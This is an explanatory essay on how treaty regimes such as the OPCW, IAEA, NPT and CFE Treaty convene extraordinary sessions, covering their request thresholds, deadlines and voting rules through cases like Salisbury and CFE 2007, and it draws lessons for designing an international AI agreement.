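# Extraordinary sessions and emergency convening in international regimes, and what they imply for an AI agreement

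## What is an extraordinary session, and how does one come about?

An extraordinary session is a meeting that the parties to an international agreement hold outside their regular calendar, usually because something has happened that some of them are unwilling to leave until the next scheduled meeting. A regime is a treaty together with the bodies and rules that states have built around it, and the international regimes for chemical weapons, nuclear energy and disease all have some arrangement for unscheduled meetings. The names differ, and the chemical weapons treaty uses "special session". The trigger is whatever starts the procedure, whether an event, a formal request or a measurement.

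### The bodies and the calendar

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague three organs, and most large regimes have a similar structure. The principal organ is the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year and in which every member has a seat and one vote. The Conference elects the 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms, taking into account region and the importance of each country's chemical industry. The Council meets as often as its work requires. This kind of smaller body, called an executive organ, can gather far more easily than the full membership. The Technical Secretariat handles inspections and paperwork under a Director-General, who answers to the two political bodies and may not take instructions from any government.

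The Conference also reviews how the whole treaty is working every five years. The Convention classes these reviews as special sessions too, although they are regularly scheduled and have little in common with meetings called urgently.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties but no staff of its own. It has a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in between. According to Canada and 16 other states' *Further strengthening the review process* (2010), a working paper for that year's review conference, three officials in the UN's disarmament office looked after the treaty alongside their other work.

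Drafters of AI agreements have tended to copy the fuller model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has an Executive Council, a technical body and a Director-General, and its clause on verification and consultation follows the Chemical Weapons Convention nearly word for word. But while the OPCW's council can outvote a minority, the draft treaty's council needs consensus for any step it takes on its own initiative, and each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

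### From event to vote

Suppose inspectors find signs of a banned chemical. The Technical Secretariat must tell the Executive Council about any doubt over compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned. The Council then consults that state, may ask it to fix the problem by a set date, and in grave and urgent cases goes directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. All this can happen without a meeting of the full membership.

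The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013) allow any member to request a special session by writing to the Director-General, who must immediately inform all the other members and ask whether they concur. If a third of the members do (the convening threshold), the session must open within 30 days of the original request (the convening deadline), so slow replies leave less time to organise it. The Executive Council must draw up a provisional agenda within nine days, which the Director-General sends out, and members are entitled to 21 days' notice of the opening. Together, these two periods take up the full 30 days and leave no slack. The notice period for a regular session is 90 days.

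The session covered by the OPCW's *Provisional Agenda of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) was convened close to those limits. On 29 May 2018, eleven states, including Australia, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, requested the session, and the other members were notified the same day. The Executive Council drew up the agenda on 4 June. By 14 June more than a third of the members had agreed to the request, and the session opened on 26 June, 28 days after the request. Apart from formalities, the agenda had one item, "Upholding the global ban against chemical weapons use".

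The provisional agenda of a special session may contain only the items named in the request. Adding an urgent item takes a two-thirds majority, rather than the simple majority required at a regular session. Members approve the agenda by simple majority at the start of the session, and they can remove an original item by the same majority. A third of the members can therefore force a session in The Hague, but a majority can then refuse to discuss the issue it was called for.

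The number of members needed to call a meeting differs from the number needed to make decisions at it. A quorum requires more than half of all members to be present. Procedural questions are decided by simple majority. On questions of substance, the chair first seeks consensus and, if there is none, defers the vote for 24 hours while continuing to seek it. After that, two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can decide. Under the OPCW rules, this phrase covers only members who cast a valid yes or no vote, so those who abstain or are absent are not counted.

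Abstentions can greatly reduce the number of votes needed to pass a decision. For example, an organisation of 180 members might require 60 to back a request for a meeting and 91 to attend for a quorum. If only 91 attend and 31 of them abstain, 40 of the remaining 60 votes are enough to pass a decision of substance, fewer than it took to call the meeting. This case is extreme, but it explains why diplomats try to persuade undecided members to abstain when they cannot win them over. In the Executive Council, this tactic doesn't help the side proposing a decision, because 28 of the 41 members (two-thirds) must vote yes however many abstain. The obligations a decision creates are a separate legal matter and depend on the treaty.

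### Four ways in

When parties request an extraordinary session, as they did in 2018, some governments have to put their names to a complaint and then seek support from other parties. Under other regimes, and under other clauses of the same treaty, governments do not have to do all of this.

A regime's executive organ can request an extraordinary session. The OPCW's *Report of the Third Special Session* (2008) records that the Executive Council requested the session on 5 March 2008, which it could do without the support of a third of the member states. The session opened 33 days later, on 7 April (the usual time limit does not apply if the request names another date), and 93 states took part in private. It amended the Conference's rules of procedure, which shows that an extraordinary session need not concern an emergency.

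In the health regime, an official decides whether there is an emergency, on expert advice. The International Health Regulations are the rules under which states report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out their latest amendments. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might qualify as a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). The WHO's Director-General determines whether it does, after consulting the country where the outbreak is. If the two have not agreed within 48 hours, the matter goes to a procedure involving an Emergency Committee of experts. The affected country can give its views but cannot veto the decision. This process convenes the experts rather than the states, and leads to temporary recommendations that lapse after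 three months unless the Director-General extends them.

Under an automatic rule, a specified event triggers a meeting, and nobody has to request it or judge whether it is needed. The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires the President of the General Assembly to convene a meeting within ten working days whenever a permanent member of the Security Council uses its veto. This does not apply if the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation. The state that cast the veto comes first in the list of speakers. The resolution requires only a debate, so the Assembly does not have to adopt anything.

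These routes differ mostly in who takes the political risk of calling a session. The risk falls on the governments that request one, on the majority of a council that calls one, or on the WHO's Director-General personally. With an automatic rule, states settled the political argument when they adopted it, so no one has to reopen it during a crisis. The drawback is that the rule applies regardless of circumstances, so a veto on a minor text triggers the same debate as a veto on a war.

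### When events outrun the calendar

The NPT is the standard example of a regime with no provision for extraordinary sessions. In testimony to the House of Commons of Canada in December 2004, the Canadian government described a plan for annual NPT meetings and a standing bureau that could convene extraordinary sessions. The plan was meant for events such as the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea's announcement in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. Each happened roughly two years before the next review conference.

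By 2010 Canada had 16 co-sponsors and a more exact text. The 17 states complained that parties let their preparatory meetings pass without decisions and left everything to the review conference, which might then handle it badly, as had happened in 2005. They proposed an extraordinary meeting whenever a situation threatened the "integrity or viability" of the treaty and the next scheduled meeting was more than three months away. One or more of the depositary governments, which keep the treaty's official papers, would call the meeting. They would also have to call one if a majority of the parties asked. The campaign lasted a decade and, according to the article *Overcoming the NPT's "institutional deficit"*, met opposition from states with less interest in being held to account. At the 2026 review conference, the president remarked that nobody had updated the treaty's mechanics in some 26 years.

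That conference ended on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed outcome, and the next is due in 2031. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a last attempt by the United States to save the passages on strengthening the review process by having them adopted as a separate decision. The attempt failed when Russia and China objected. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, concludes that review conferences cannot be the main forum for judging active crises.

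The lesson is sound, but 2026 is an awkward example because the regular conference happened to fall soon after the crisis began. Iran's delegate dated the start of the American and Israeli war on his country to 28 February. The conference opened two months later, on 27 April, and gave the parties four weeks together, but the talks still broke down over a single paragraph on Iran. A faster meeting that also needed consensus would probably have broken down as well. The treaty's rules of procedure do allow votes on substance, though as of 2010 the parties had never held one. An extraordinary session lets the parties meet sooner, but it doesn't resolve a deadlock when one or two states can block any decision.

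### The case for arranging crisis meetings in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may become feasible only in a crisis. In ordinary times, it argues, the United States and China put national advantage first, private companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and international bodies have no power to enforce rules. A serious shock shortens the time for deciding and makes a veto more damaging to the country that uses it. But the opening is brief, and governments in a hurry usually turn to existing mechanisms rather than build new ones.

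Their best evidence for that last step is the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain coordinated its response through its recently created National Cyber Security Centre and reformed its emergency arrangements afterwards. Very little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. They want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties in calm times, with agreed red lines whose breach would trigger protocols. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which a full draft had existed for years. That example is better evidence for the value of preparation than for the value of a crisis, because the missing element was political agreement, which governments reached without a disaster prompting them.

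An obvious objection is that rules made in a crisis can be poor, and the paper concedes much of it: crises "have not reliably produced good governance". After the 2008 financial crisis, a few rich economies wrote the new banking rules, and poorer countries that had suffered from the crash had to live with them. COVID-19 is stronger evidence against the argument. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments then acted separately while more than seven million people died by the official count. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to disputed origins, politicised expertise and the ease of blaming a culprit. A serious AI incident could well have all of those features. The paper's three case studies, chosen for their contrasts, also cannot show how often a crisis leads to lasting rules of any quality.

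Still, the reply is a stronger argument against improvising than against preparing. States can settle who may call a meeting, who has a seat at it and what majority decides before anyone knows whom those rules will favour. Speed also limits what such a meeting can do. The paper predicts that consensus-based multilateral talks will be too slow for the emergency response itself, and relies instead on back-channels and technical teams for the first hours and days. On the OPCW's timetable, a session may open four weeks after the request, which is late for containing a malfunctioning system but soon enough for states to agree on what should follow.

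A conference of all the parties at least addresses the complaint about exclusion, because it gives small states a vote, which they lacked when the banking rules were written. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would partly lose this advantage, because it places power in an Executive Council without specifying which countries would belong to it.

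## How many parties must ask, and how soon must the meeting follow?

The chemical weapons rule, which requires a request from a third of the members and a meeting within 30 days, falls somewhere in the middle of the range. Any one party to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limits tanks, artillery and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals, can force a conference of all the parties within 15 days. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a majority of members must request a session, and four months can pass between the first request and the opening.

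### The rules side by side

Under Article V of the IAEA Statute, the Director General convenes a special session of the General Conference, where every member has a seat, if a majority of members or the Board of Governors, the agency's executive organ, requests one. The IAEA's *Rules of Procedure of the General Conference*, as amended to 1989, set the timetable. When a single member requests a session, the Director General asks the others whether they agree, and a majority must do so within 30 days. The session must then open within 90 days. A request from the Board skips the poll of members.

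The treaties on climate change and the ozone layer share nearly identical wording. The UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* allows any party to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change to request an extraordinary session in writing. At least a third of the parties must support the request within six months of receiving it from the secretariat. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of Procedure for Meetings of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* set the same test, then allow up to 90 more days before the meeting opens.

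The climate regime has the same 90-day limit, but only in the draft rules that UNFCCC (1996) circulated. The second climate conference failed to adopt the rules because governments could not agree on the majorities needed for substantive decisions, but its president ruled that they should apply anyway. The one-third threshold is treaty law, so it had much more legal force than the deadline.

CITES (1973), the convention on trade in endangered species, provides for extraordinary meetings "at any time" if a third of the parties ask in writing, but its convening clause sets no deadline. The UN Human Rights Council also requires a request from a third of its 47 members, and it aims to open special sessions within five working days. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the party requesting an extraordinary conference must explain which "exceptional circumstances" it has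 in mind (Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, *Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties to the CFE Treaty*, 2007).

| Regime | Who may ask | Support needed | Latest opening | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Any party | None | 15 days after the request | Art. XXI.2 |
| UN Human Rights Council | Any Council member | One third of the Council | In principle, 5 working days after the formal request | Rule 6; para. 122 |
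| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member, or the Executive Council | One third of members; none if the Council asks | 30 days after the request, unless it names another date | Art. VIII.12 |
| IAEA | Any member, or the Board | Majority of members within 30 days; none if the Board asks | 90 days after the majority concurs or the Board asks | Statute Art. V.A; Rules 3–5 |
| Montreal Protocol | Any party | One third of parties within six months | 90 days after support reaches one third | Art. 11.2; Rule 4 |
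| Climate convention | Any party | One third of parties within six months | 90 days after support reaches one third (draft rule) | Art. 7.5; draft Rule 4 |
| CITES | Parties acting together | One third of parties | None in the clause | Art. XI.2 |

The conferences of the chemical weapons, climate and ozone treaties can also call an extra meeting themselves, but only while they are in session.

A threshold set as a share of the membership has to be rounded up to a whole number of states. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model UN conference, reproduces a 2024 OPCW document that counts 193 parties. A third of 193 is 64.3, so a request needs 65 supporters. In the Human Rights Council, a third of the 47 members rounds up to 16. CITES has 184 parties according to SPREP's *MEA Factsheets* (2025), a guide to environmental treaties for Pacific governments, so a third rounds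 up to 62.

The same share can therefore require very different amounts of work. A government in Geneva needs 15 allies, all with diplomats in the city. A government seeking a CITES meeting needs 61, some of which may have no particular interest in the species concerned.

### What low and high thresholds protect

A low threshold protects outnumbered states, as the CFE Treaty shows. By 2007, 22 of its 30 parties belonged to NATO. If the treaty had required a third of the parties to support a request, the eight parties outside NATO could not have reached ten even if all of them had agreed. Russia got a conference in June 2007 only because the treaty let a single party call one.

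High thresholds protect other members from meetings they do not want. Extraordinary sessions take money and diplomats' time, and a government that can call them at will can also use them for publicity. A majority threshold also makes it unlikely that members will strike the only item from the agenda, as a majority can at the OPCW. When members call an IAEA session, more than half of them have already asked for it.

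A majority of members is hard to get in an emergency. Governments that depend on the accused state for trade or security may prefer not to reply, and under the IAEA's rule silence has the same effect as a refusal. The Board can also request a session, which makes up for much of this, but only if the Board is willing to act. The right threshold for members therefore depends partly on who sits in the executive organ and how it votes. A treaty with a strong council can set a high threshold, but a low one is more important when the council acts only by consensus, as in the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence.

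### When the agreement has only a few parties

An agreement on advanced AI might begin with two, five or ten states. Requiring a fixed share of the parties to request a meeting works for 193 parties but gives odd results with so few.

| Parties | One third | Majority | Others the requester must persuade under a one-third rule | The same, if the requester does not count towards the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
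| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 193 | 65 | 97 | 64 | 65 |

In an agreement with two parties, a one-third rule lets either state call a meeting alone. A majority rule requires both to agree, which lets a state suspected of a breach block any meeting about it. With five parties, a state needs one other to join its request under the one-third rule and two others under the majority rule.

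The last two columns differ because treaties don't always make clear whether the state that makes the request counts as one of its supporters. Under CITES it does, because a third of the parties must sign the request. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls for a session when "requested by any member and supported by one third of the members", which is ambiguous. The answer changes the total by one, which hardly matters in an organisation of 193 members, but in an agreement between two powers it determines whether the second can veto the session, so the drafters would need to settle it in the text.

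Alliances also matter more in small groups. Suppose that at least a third of the parties must ask for a meeting, and that six of the ten parties are close allies. The other four are just enough to call one, but if one of them changes sides, the remaining three can't.

Drafters can avoid some of this by writing a number instead of a share. Under the CFE Treaty, for example, three parties can require a conference on amendments. Unlike a share, a fixed number becomes easier to reach as membership grows, because three is a majority of five parties but only a tenth of 30. If an AI agreement is meant to start small and expand, a threshold of one party might be right at first but too low later. The text could provide for the change in advance, for example by letting any one party call a meeting until there are ten parties and requiring a third of the parties after that.

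### Why the deadline matters as much as the threshold

The ozone and chemical weapons treaties both require the support of a third of the parties, but their timetables differ greatly. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties have six months to support a request after the secretariat circulates it, and the meeting can take place up to 90 days after that, so the whole process can take nine months. Even if a third of the parties replied on the first day, the secretariat would still have to give two months' notice. The parties also hold an ordinary meeting every year. A government whose problem arises at a random point in the year would wait about six months on average for the next one, which is less than the nine months the emergency procedure can take.

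The IAEA's two stages can take up to 120 days in total, and its notice rule sets a minimum of 30 days. The OPCW has a single period that starts with the original request, so an undecided government cannot postpone the session by answering slowly. That seems the better design for urgent matters, because under a two-stage rule, states that hope the issue will lose attention can use up the first stage without voting against a meeting.

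The UN Human Rights Council is faster than any of these treaty conferences. Its rules call for a special session two to five working days after the formal request, lasting no more than three days. During the crackdown on protests in Myanmar, a letter requesting a session was dated Thursday, 27 September 2007, and the session adopted a resolution without a vote the following Tuesday, 2 October (UN Human Rights Council 2007). The Council can act this quickly partly because it meets for at least ten weeks a year and its members keep diplomats in Geneva. A treaty whose delegates have to fly in from their capitals could not easily match that speed.

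Parties can also save time by deciding in writing instead of meeting in person. In 2021 the secretariat of the UN Convention to Combat Desertification circulated a request for an extraordinary session to approve an interim budget (UNCCD 2021). If a third of the parties supported the request, the parties would decide in writing between 6 and 9 December under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a party objects in time. This procedure suits an undisputed budget but would work badly for an accusation, because the accused state could block the decision by objecting.

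Short deadlines give governments with small foreign ministries little time to prepare, and technical staff may not yet know what happened. An AI developer investigating why a system misbehaved could well need more than 15 days, and a session that opened before the findings were ready might have only suspicions to discuss. Parties could meet early to hear what is known and set a date to resume, which is better than waiting for certainty before calling a meeting.

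Other notice periods can also delay action, even when a treaty lets its parties meet quickly. CITES permits a meeting at any time, but SPREP explains that a proposal to add a species to the two main lists must reach the secretariat at least 150 days before the meeting that considers it. A government seeking emergency protection for a species would therefore be delayed more by this five-month notice period than by the threshold for calling a meeting.

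### Uniting for Peace: a meeting within 24 hours

The UN General Assembly has the shortest deadline of all, set by its resolution *Uniting for peace*, which it adopted on 3 November 1950 to get round vetoes in the Security Council. According to the UN's voting record, 52 states voted in favour, five voted against, one abstained and two did not vote. The resolution applies when disagreement among the Council's permanent members stops it from acting on a threat to peace. The Assembly then takes up the matter and can recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

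If the Assembly is not already sitting, it can meet in emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. Under the text that the UN General Assembly (1950) adopted, the request could come from any seven members of the Security Council or from a majority of UN members, which today means 97 of 193. The seven need not include a permanent member, and the Council treats the request as a procedural matter, so a permanent member that can veto other Council decisions cannot veto sending the matter to the Assembly.

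The Council had not used the procedure for a long time when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Council discussed the situation on 21 and 23 February. On 25 February, according to the United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2022), Russia vetoed a draft resolution that 82 states had sponsored. The draft would have deplored Russia's aggression "in the strongest terms".

On Sunday 27 February the Council met again and voted to call an emergency special session, with eleven members in favour, Russia against, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining. The operative part of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2623 (2022)* (2022) is a single sentence, which left very little to negotiate. UN News' *Security Council vote sets up emergency UN General Assembly session on Ukraine crisis* (2022) reported that the Assembly would meet the next day, Monday 28 February,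 three days after the veto. Two of those days had passed before the Council voted.

The Council's 2022 request for an emergency special session was its first in four decades. There were many wars and vetoes in that time, so the existence of a quick procedure is evidently not enough to get it used. Supporters also have to gather the votes, and in 2022 the sponsors of the vetoed draft already had plenty. The automatic debate that the Assembly introduced later that year removes the need to gather votes, though it allows ten working days instead of 24 hours.

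Few treaties could copy the deadline, which is practical because nearly every state has a permanent mission in New York and the Assembly's officers and staff are there all year. The rule on vetoes is easier to copy. To get the leading AI powers to join, an AI agreement might well give them a veto over its council's decisions. It could still class calling a meeting as a procedural question, decided by an ordinary majority.

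### The CFE conference of June 2007

The CFE Treaty came out of talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and set equal limits for two groups of states. The Warsaw Pact then dissolved and several of its members joined NATO. In 1999 the parties agreed on an adapted treaty with a separate limit for each country. Russia ratified it, but the NATO members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when the parties adopted the new text.

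On 26 April 2007 President Vladimir Putin threatened to stop observing the original treaty unless NATO countries moved ahead with ratification. On 28 May Russia asked the Netherlands, the treaty's depositary, for an extraordinary conference. It cited NATO's enlargement and the alliance's "foot-dragging" over ratification as the exceptional circumstances. The conference opened in Vienna on 12 June, the fifteenth day after the request and the last day the treaty allowed.

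Russia brought six proposals, which RFE/RL's *Russia* (2007), a report from Vienna by the American-funded broadcaster, lists. It wanted:

- the adapted treaty in force by 1 July 2008
- an end to the special "flank" limits on where it could station forces inside its own territory
- lower ceilings for NATO, to make up for the alliance's new members
- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania brought into the treaty
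- a definition of "substantial combat forces", which bore on planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania
- agreed conditions for new countries to join

On 13 June the 22 NATO members tabled a draft final document. NATO's *Statement by Italian Delegation at CFE Extraordinary Conference* (2007), to which the draft was attached, described it as a constructive response to Russia's concerns. The draft offered joint efforts to bring the adapted treaty into force, another extraordinary conference in the autumn of 2007 and a seminar in the winter of 2008. But it tied progress to the promises of 1999, so the central dispute remained unresolved. The conference closed on 15 June without a joint statement.

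Four weeks later, on 13 July, Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation. Loshchinin (2007), in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*, passed on the foreign ministry's explanation to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. Russia would stop providing information and receiving inspectors, and would not consider itself bound by any limits on its conventional arms. The ministry complained that Russia's partners had not answered its "concrete proposals" constructively, so the failed conference had, among other things, given Russia a reason it could cite for suspending.

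The convening rule was not to blame for this. A state that had no hope of collecting ten supporters got its meeting on time and on the stated subject. More time would probably not have helped, since the parties had been arguing over ratification for more than seven years and talks between Russia and NATO had failed earlier in 2007. Neither side was prepared to make a concession. Short deadlines are most useful when the parties need facts or a joint response, and much less useful in an old dispute whose terms everyone knows.

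If a party gives notice of withdrawal from the CFE Treaty, Article XXI.4 requires the depositary to open a conference within 21 days, and no other party has to ask for it. Russia later exposed a gap in this rule when it suspended its participation, a step for which the treaty has no provision. It stopped carrying out the treaty without triggering the automatic conference. Hollis (2007), in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, noted that Russia gave the 150 days' notice required for withdrawal, but doubted whether a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend. He suggested that Russia may have chosen suspension because Russian law allowed the president to suspend a treaty by decree but not to end it.

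Other parties could still have requested a conference. American Diplomacy's *CFE Will It Remain a Cornerstone of European Security* (2007) reports that NATO called for one and Russia rejected it. Under the treaty, any single NATO member could have insisted, but the conference could not have brought the inspectors back if Russia ignored it.

Russia triggered the automatic clause only on 9 June 2023, when it gave formal notice of withdrawal. It also asked the depositary to convene the conference, according to a notice from the Dutch government (2023). The parties met on 29 June, 20 days after the notice. Russia's deputy foreign minister told them that his country would leave on 7 November regardless, as TASS reported in *Russia to quit CFE Treaty on November 7, 2023, no matter what* (2023). Dunay (2023), in *After withdrawal, what*, written the day before the conference, expected the withdrawal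 to make little practical difference, because Russia had not applied the treaty since 2007. A meeting might have mattered 16 years earlier, when Russia stopped applying it. A similar clause in an AI agreement would do better to cover any announcement that a party will stop admitting inspectors or sending reports, whatever legal term the party uses.

### Leaving the nuclear treaty

The NPT has no such clause. A party that wants to leave must notify the UN Security Council, but nothing obliges the other parties to meet. Hollis recounts that when North Korea gave 90 days' notice in 1993, the three depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly questioned whether its reasons met the treaty's test of "extraordinary events". The Security Council asked the country to reconsider, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993. A state may therefore change course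 after giving notice, so talks before a withdrawal takes effect can be useful.

Under Canada's 2010 proposal for extraordinary NPT meetings, a majority of the parties (96 of 191) could have required a meeting if no depositary called one. The proposal's three-month limit suits withdrawals well. Without it, a state that gave 90 days' notice would have left the treaty before the other parties met if the next scheduled meeting was more than 90 days away.

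Even so, under the proposal someone still had to judge whether the treaty was in danger, and a depositary friendly to the departing state might decide that it was not. The CFE clause avoids that judgement because its trigger is a notice of withdrawal. The notice is a dated document from the government concerned, so nobody can dispute that it was given or who gave it.

An automatic meeting also has to fit inside the withdrawal notice period. The IAEA's timetable of up to 120 days would be too slow for a party leaving the NPT on 90 days' notice. The CFE Treaty requires the conference to open by day 21 of the 150-day notice period, which leaves more than four months to persuade the departing government to stay.

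## What did the OPCW's emergency meetings on Syria and Salisbury achieve?

The OPCW checks that its members destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. By November 2018 it had verified the destruction of more than 96% of declared stockpiles, according to Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*. Until June 2018 it had no mandate of its own to say who was responsible for an attack. An extraordinary session that month gave it one for Syria, over the objections of Russia, China and India. The investigations that followed led the OPCW to suspend a member's rights for the first time.

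The Executive Council handles most of the OPCW's urgent business. By its own numbering, it held its 33rd meeting outside regular sessions in September 2013 and its 68th in July 2025. The full Conference held only four special sessions in its first 21 years, not counting its five-yearly reviews.

### Syria's declared stockpile

On 27 September 2013 the Executive Council adopted a decision on destroying Syria's chemical weapons, 17 days before the Convention took effect for Syria on 14 October. The Council acted this quickly in large part because Russia and the United States had already agreed on the outline of a plan. A second decision, on 15 November, set out the detailed requirements.

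The remaining argument was over who would run the operation. Ahmet Uzumcu (2024), the Director-General at the time, recalled in a speech that he had wanted the OPCW to lead with the UN's help, while the UN had wanted the reverse. They settled on a joint mission, and more than 30 countries and the European Union contributed to its trust fund.

Between 2013 and 2016, the mission and its partners removed over 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons from Syria during its civil war and destroyed them. The OPCW confirmed in a January report (OPCW, 2026) that all the declared chemicals taken out of Syria in 2014 had been destroyed, and in a May report (OPCW, 2026) that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed too. These are the largest practical results of any emergency meeting in this regime. But they cover only what Syria declared, and Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons.

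### Losing the joint investigation

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. Its mandate was for one year, and in November 2016 the Council renewed it for another. The mechanism attributed six attacks, four to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State. The deadliest was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017.

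The Executive Council met over Khan Shaykhun nine days after the attack, and on 20 April it rejected a Russian-Iranian draft for a new inquiry. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2017) thanked Algeria, China, South Africa and Sudan for supporting the draft. That autumn the joint mechanism blamed Syria for the attack, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate. Inspectors could still confirm attacks after that, but no international body was responsible for identifying the attackers in unresolved cases.

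### Three Council meetings in April 2018

On 4 March 2018 an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the parties added to the treaty's lists in 2019. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain asked the OPCW's Technical Secretariat to collect its own samples and identify the chemical.

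Russia called a meeting of the Executive Council before the results were ready. The OPCW's *Request by the Russian Federation to Convene a Meeting* (2018), dated 30 March, set the meeting for 4 April. Kalamanov and Rybalchenko (2018), in *Statement by G.V. Kalamanov*, justified the meeting by citing the tension that Britain's accusations had created. Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain.

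Russia's proposal needed 28 votes and received six. Fifteen members voted against it and 17 abstained, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW* (2018). Two others were absent and one had no right to vote. The proposal would have received only 23 votes even if every abstaining member had supported it.

Canada's ambassador, Nölke (2018), in *Statement of Canada to the 57th Meeting of the OPCW Executive Council*, called Russia's meeting "an abuse of the privileges of Council membership" and said any debate was premature because the Secretariat had not yet published findings. The complaint about timing was fair. The Council met again on Salisbury two weeks later, on 18 April, at Britain's request and when the inspectors' report was available. Still, an accused state has an obvious interest in being heard early, and Russia's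 meeting did not stop the laboratory work.

Between the two Salisbury meetings, the Executive Council met on 16 April about Douma, a Syrian town where an attack earlier that month had killed dozens of people. Russia and Iran proposed a short text supporting the inspectors' mission there. Russia's envoy told the state news agency TASS that the Council declined to vote on it (*OPCW refuses to vote Russian-Iranian draft resolution on Syria*, 2018).

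On 13 April Dutch military intelligence caught Russian intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to break into its networks, and escorted them out of the country. In *Chemical weapons*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, McLeish describes the episode and how the Syrian and British cases strained the organisation that year.

OPCW inspectors confirmed that the poison used in Salisbury was a nerve agent, but they were acting on a direct British request to the Secretariat and would have reached the same result without a meeting. They did not say who had used it, because that would have required a wider mandate.

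### Getting the session called

Governments that wanted attribution faced a Russian veto in the Security Council and the fixed 28-vote requirement in the Executive Council. The Conference offered an easier route because no state had a veto there and abstentions did not count against a proposal.

In January 2018, France launched a partnership against impunity for chemical attacks. On 18 May, 34 of its members met in Paris and called for a special session (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, 2018). The formal letter followed on 29 May. Sanders-Zakre writes that it came from Britain and 11 other countries, but the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists 11 states in total, including Britain.

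By early June, the necessary 65 states had backed the request for the session. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela told the Executive Council that they doubted the sponsors' motives. It was too late for them to stop the session, but they could still take part and try to make it fail.

### Two days in The Hague

The session opened at 9:52 on 26 June with 152 states taking part. Opponents could first challenge it in the vote on the agenda, which passed by 98 votes to nine. Botswana, Uganda and Uzbekistan voted to hold the debate but voted against the resulting decision the next day.

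Britain had circulated a revised draft decision on 22 June with the support of 30 other states. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and Britain and France spoke against all five. No amendment won more than 23 votes, and each had at least 76 against it. Russia and China had their own draft, which they withdrew in favour of one from Burundi.

On 27 June the Conference adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24. McLeish counts 26 abstentions, a figure the official report omits. Burundi then withdrew its draft, and the session closed at 21:07, about 35 hours after it had opened. It could not have been much shorter, because the rules require a 24-hour delay before a contested vote.

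The two-thirds rule counted only the 106 states that voted yes or no, so the draft needed 71 votes and passed with 82. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88 and fallen six short. A rule requiring two-thirds of the whole membership would have raised the threshold to 129. Some abstaining states might have voted differently under a stricter rule, but the sponsors would have had to win them over, which they did not need to do in 2018.

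### What the decision authorised

The decision, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), has three provisions on attribution, each with a different legal weight.

Paragraph 10 instructs the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. It covers past or future attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed or considers likely, except those the joint mechanism had already reported on. The Secretariat must send its findings to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General.

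Paragraph 20 lets the Director-General lend experts to any member that is investigating a possible attack on its own territory and asks for help finding the culprits, but the member runs the investigation.

Paragraph 19 affirms that those responsible for any chemical attack on a member's territory should be identified. It refers to "universal attribution" and the value of independent investigations by the Secretariat, but contains no instruction to set one up.

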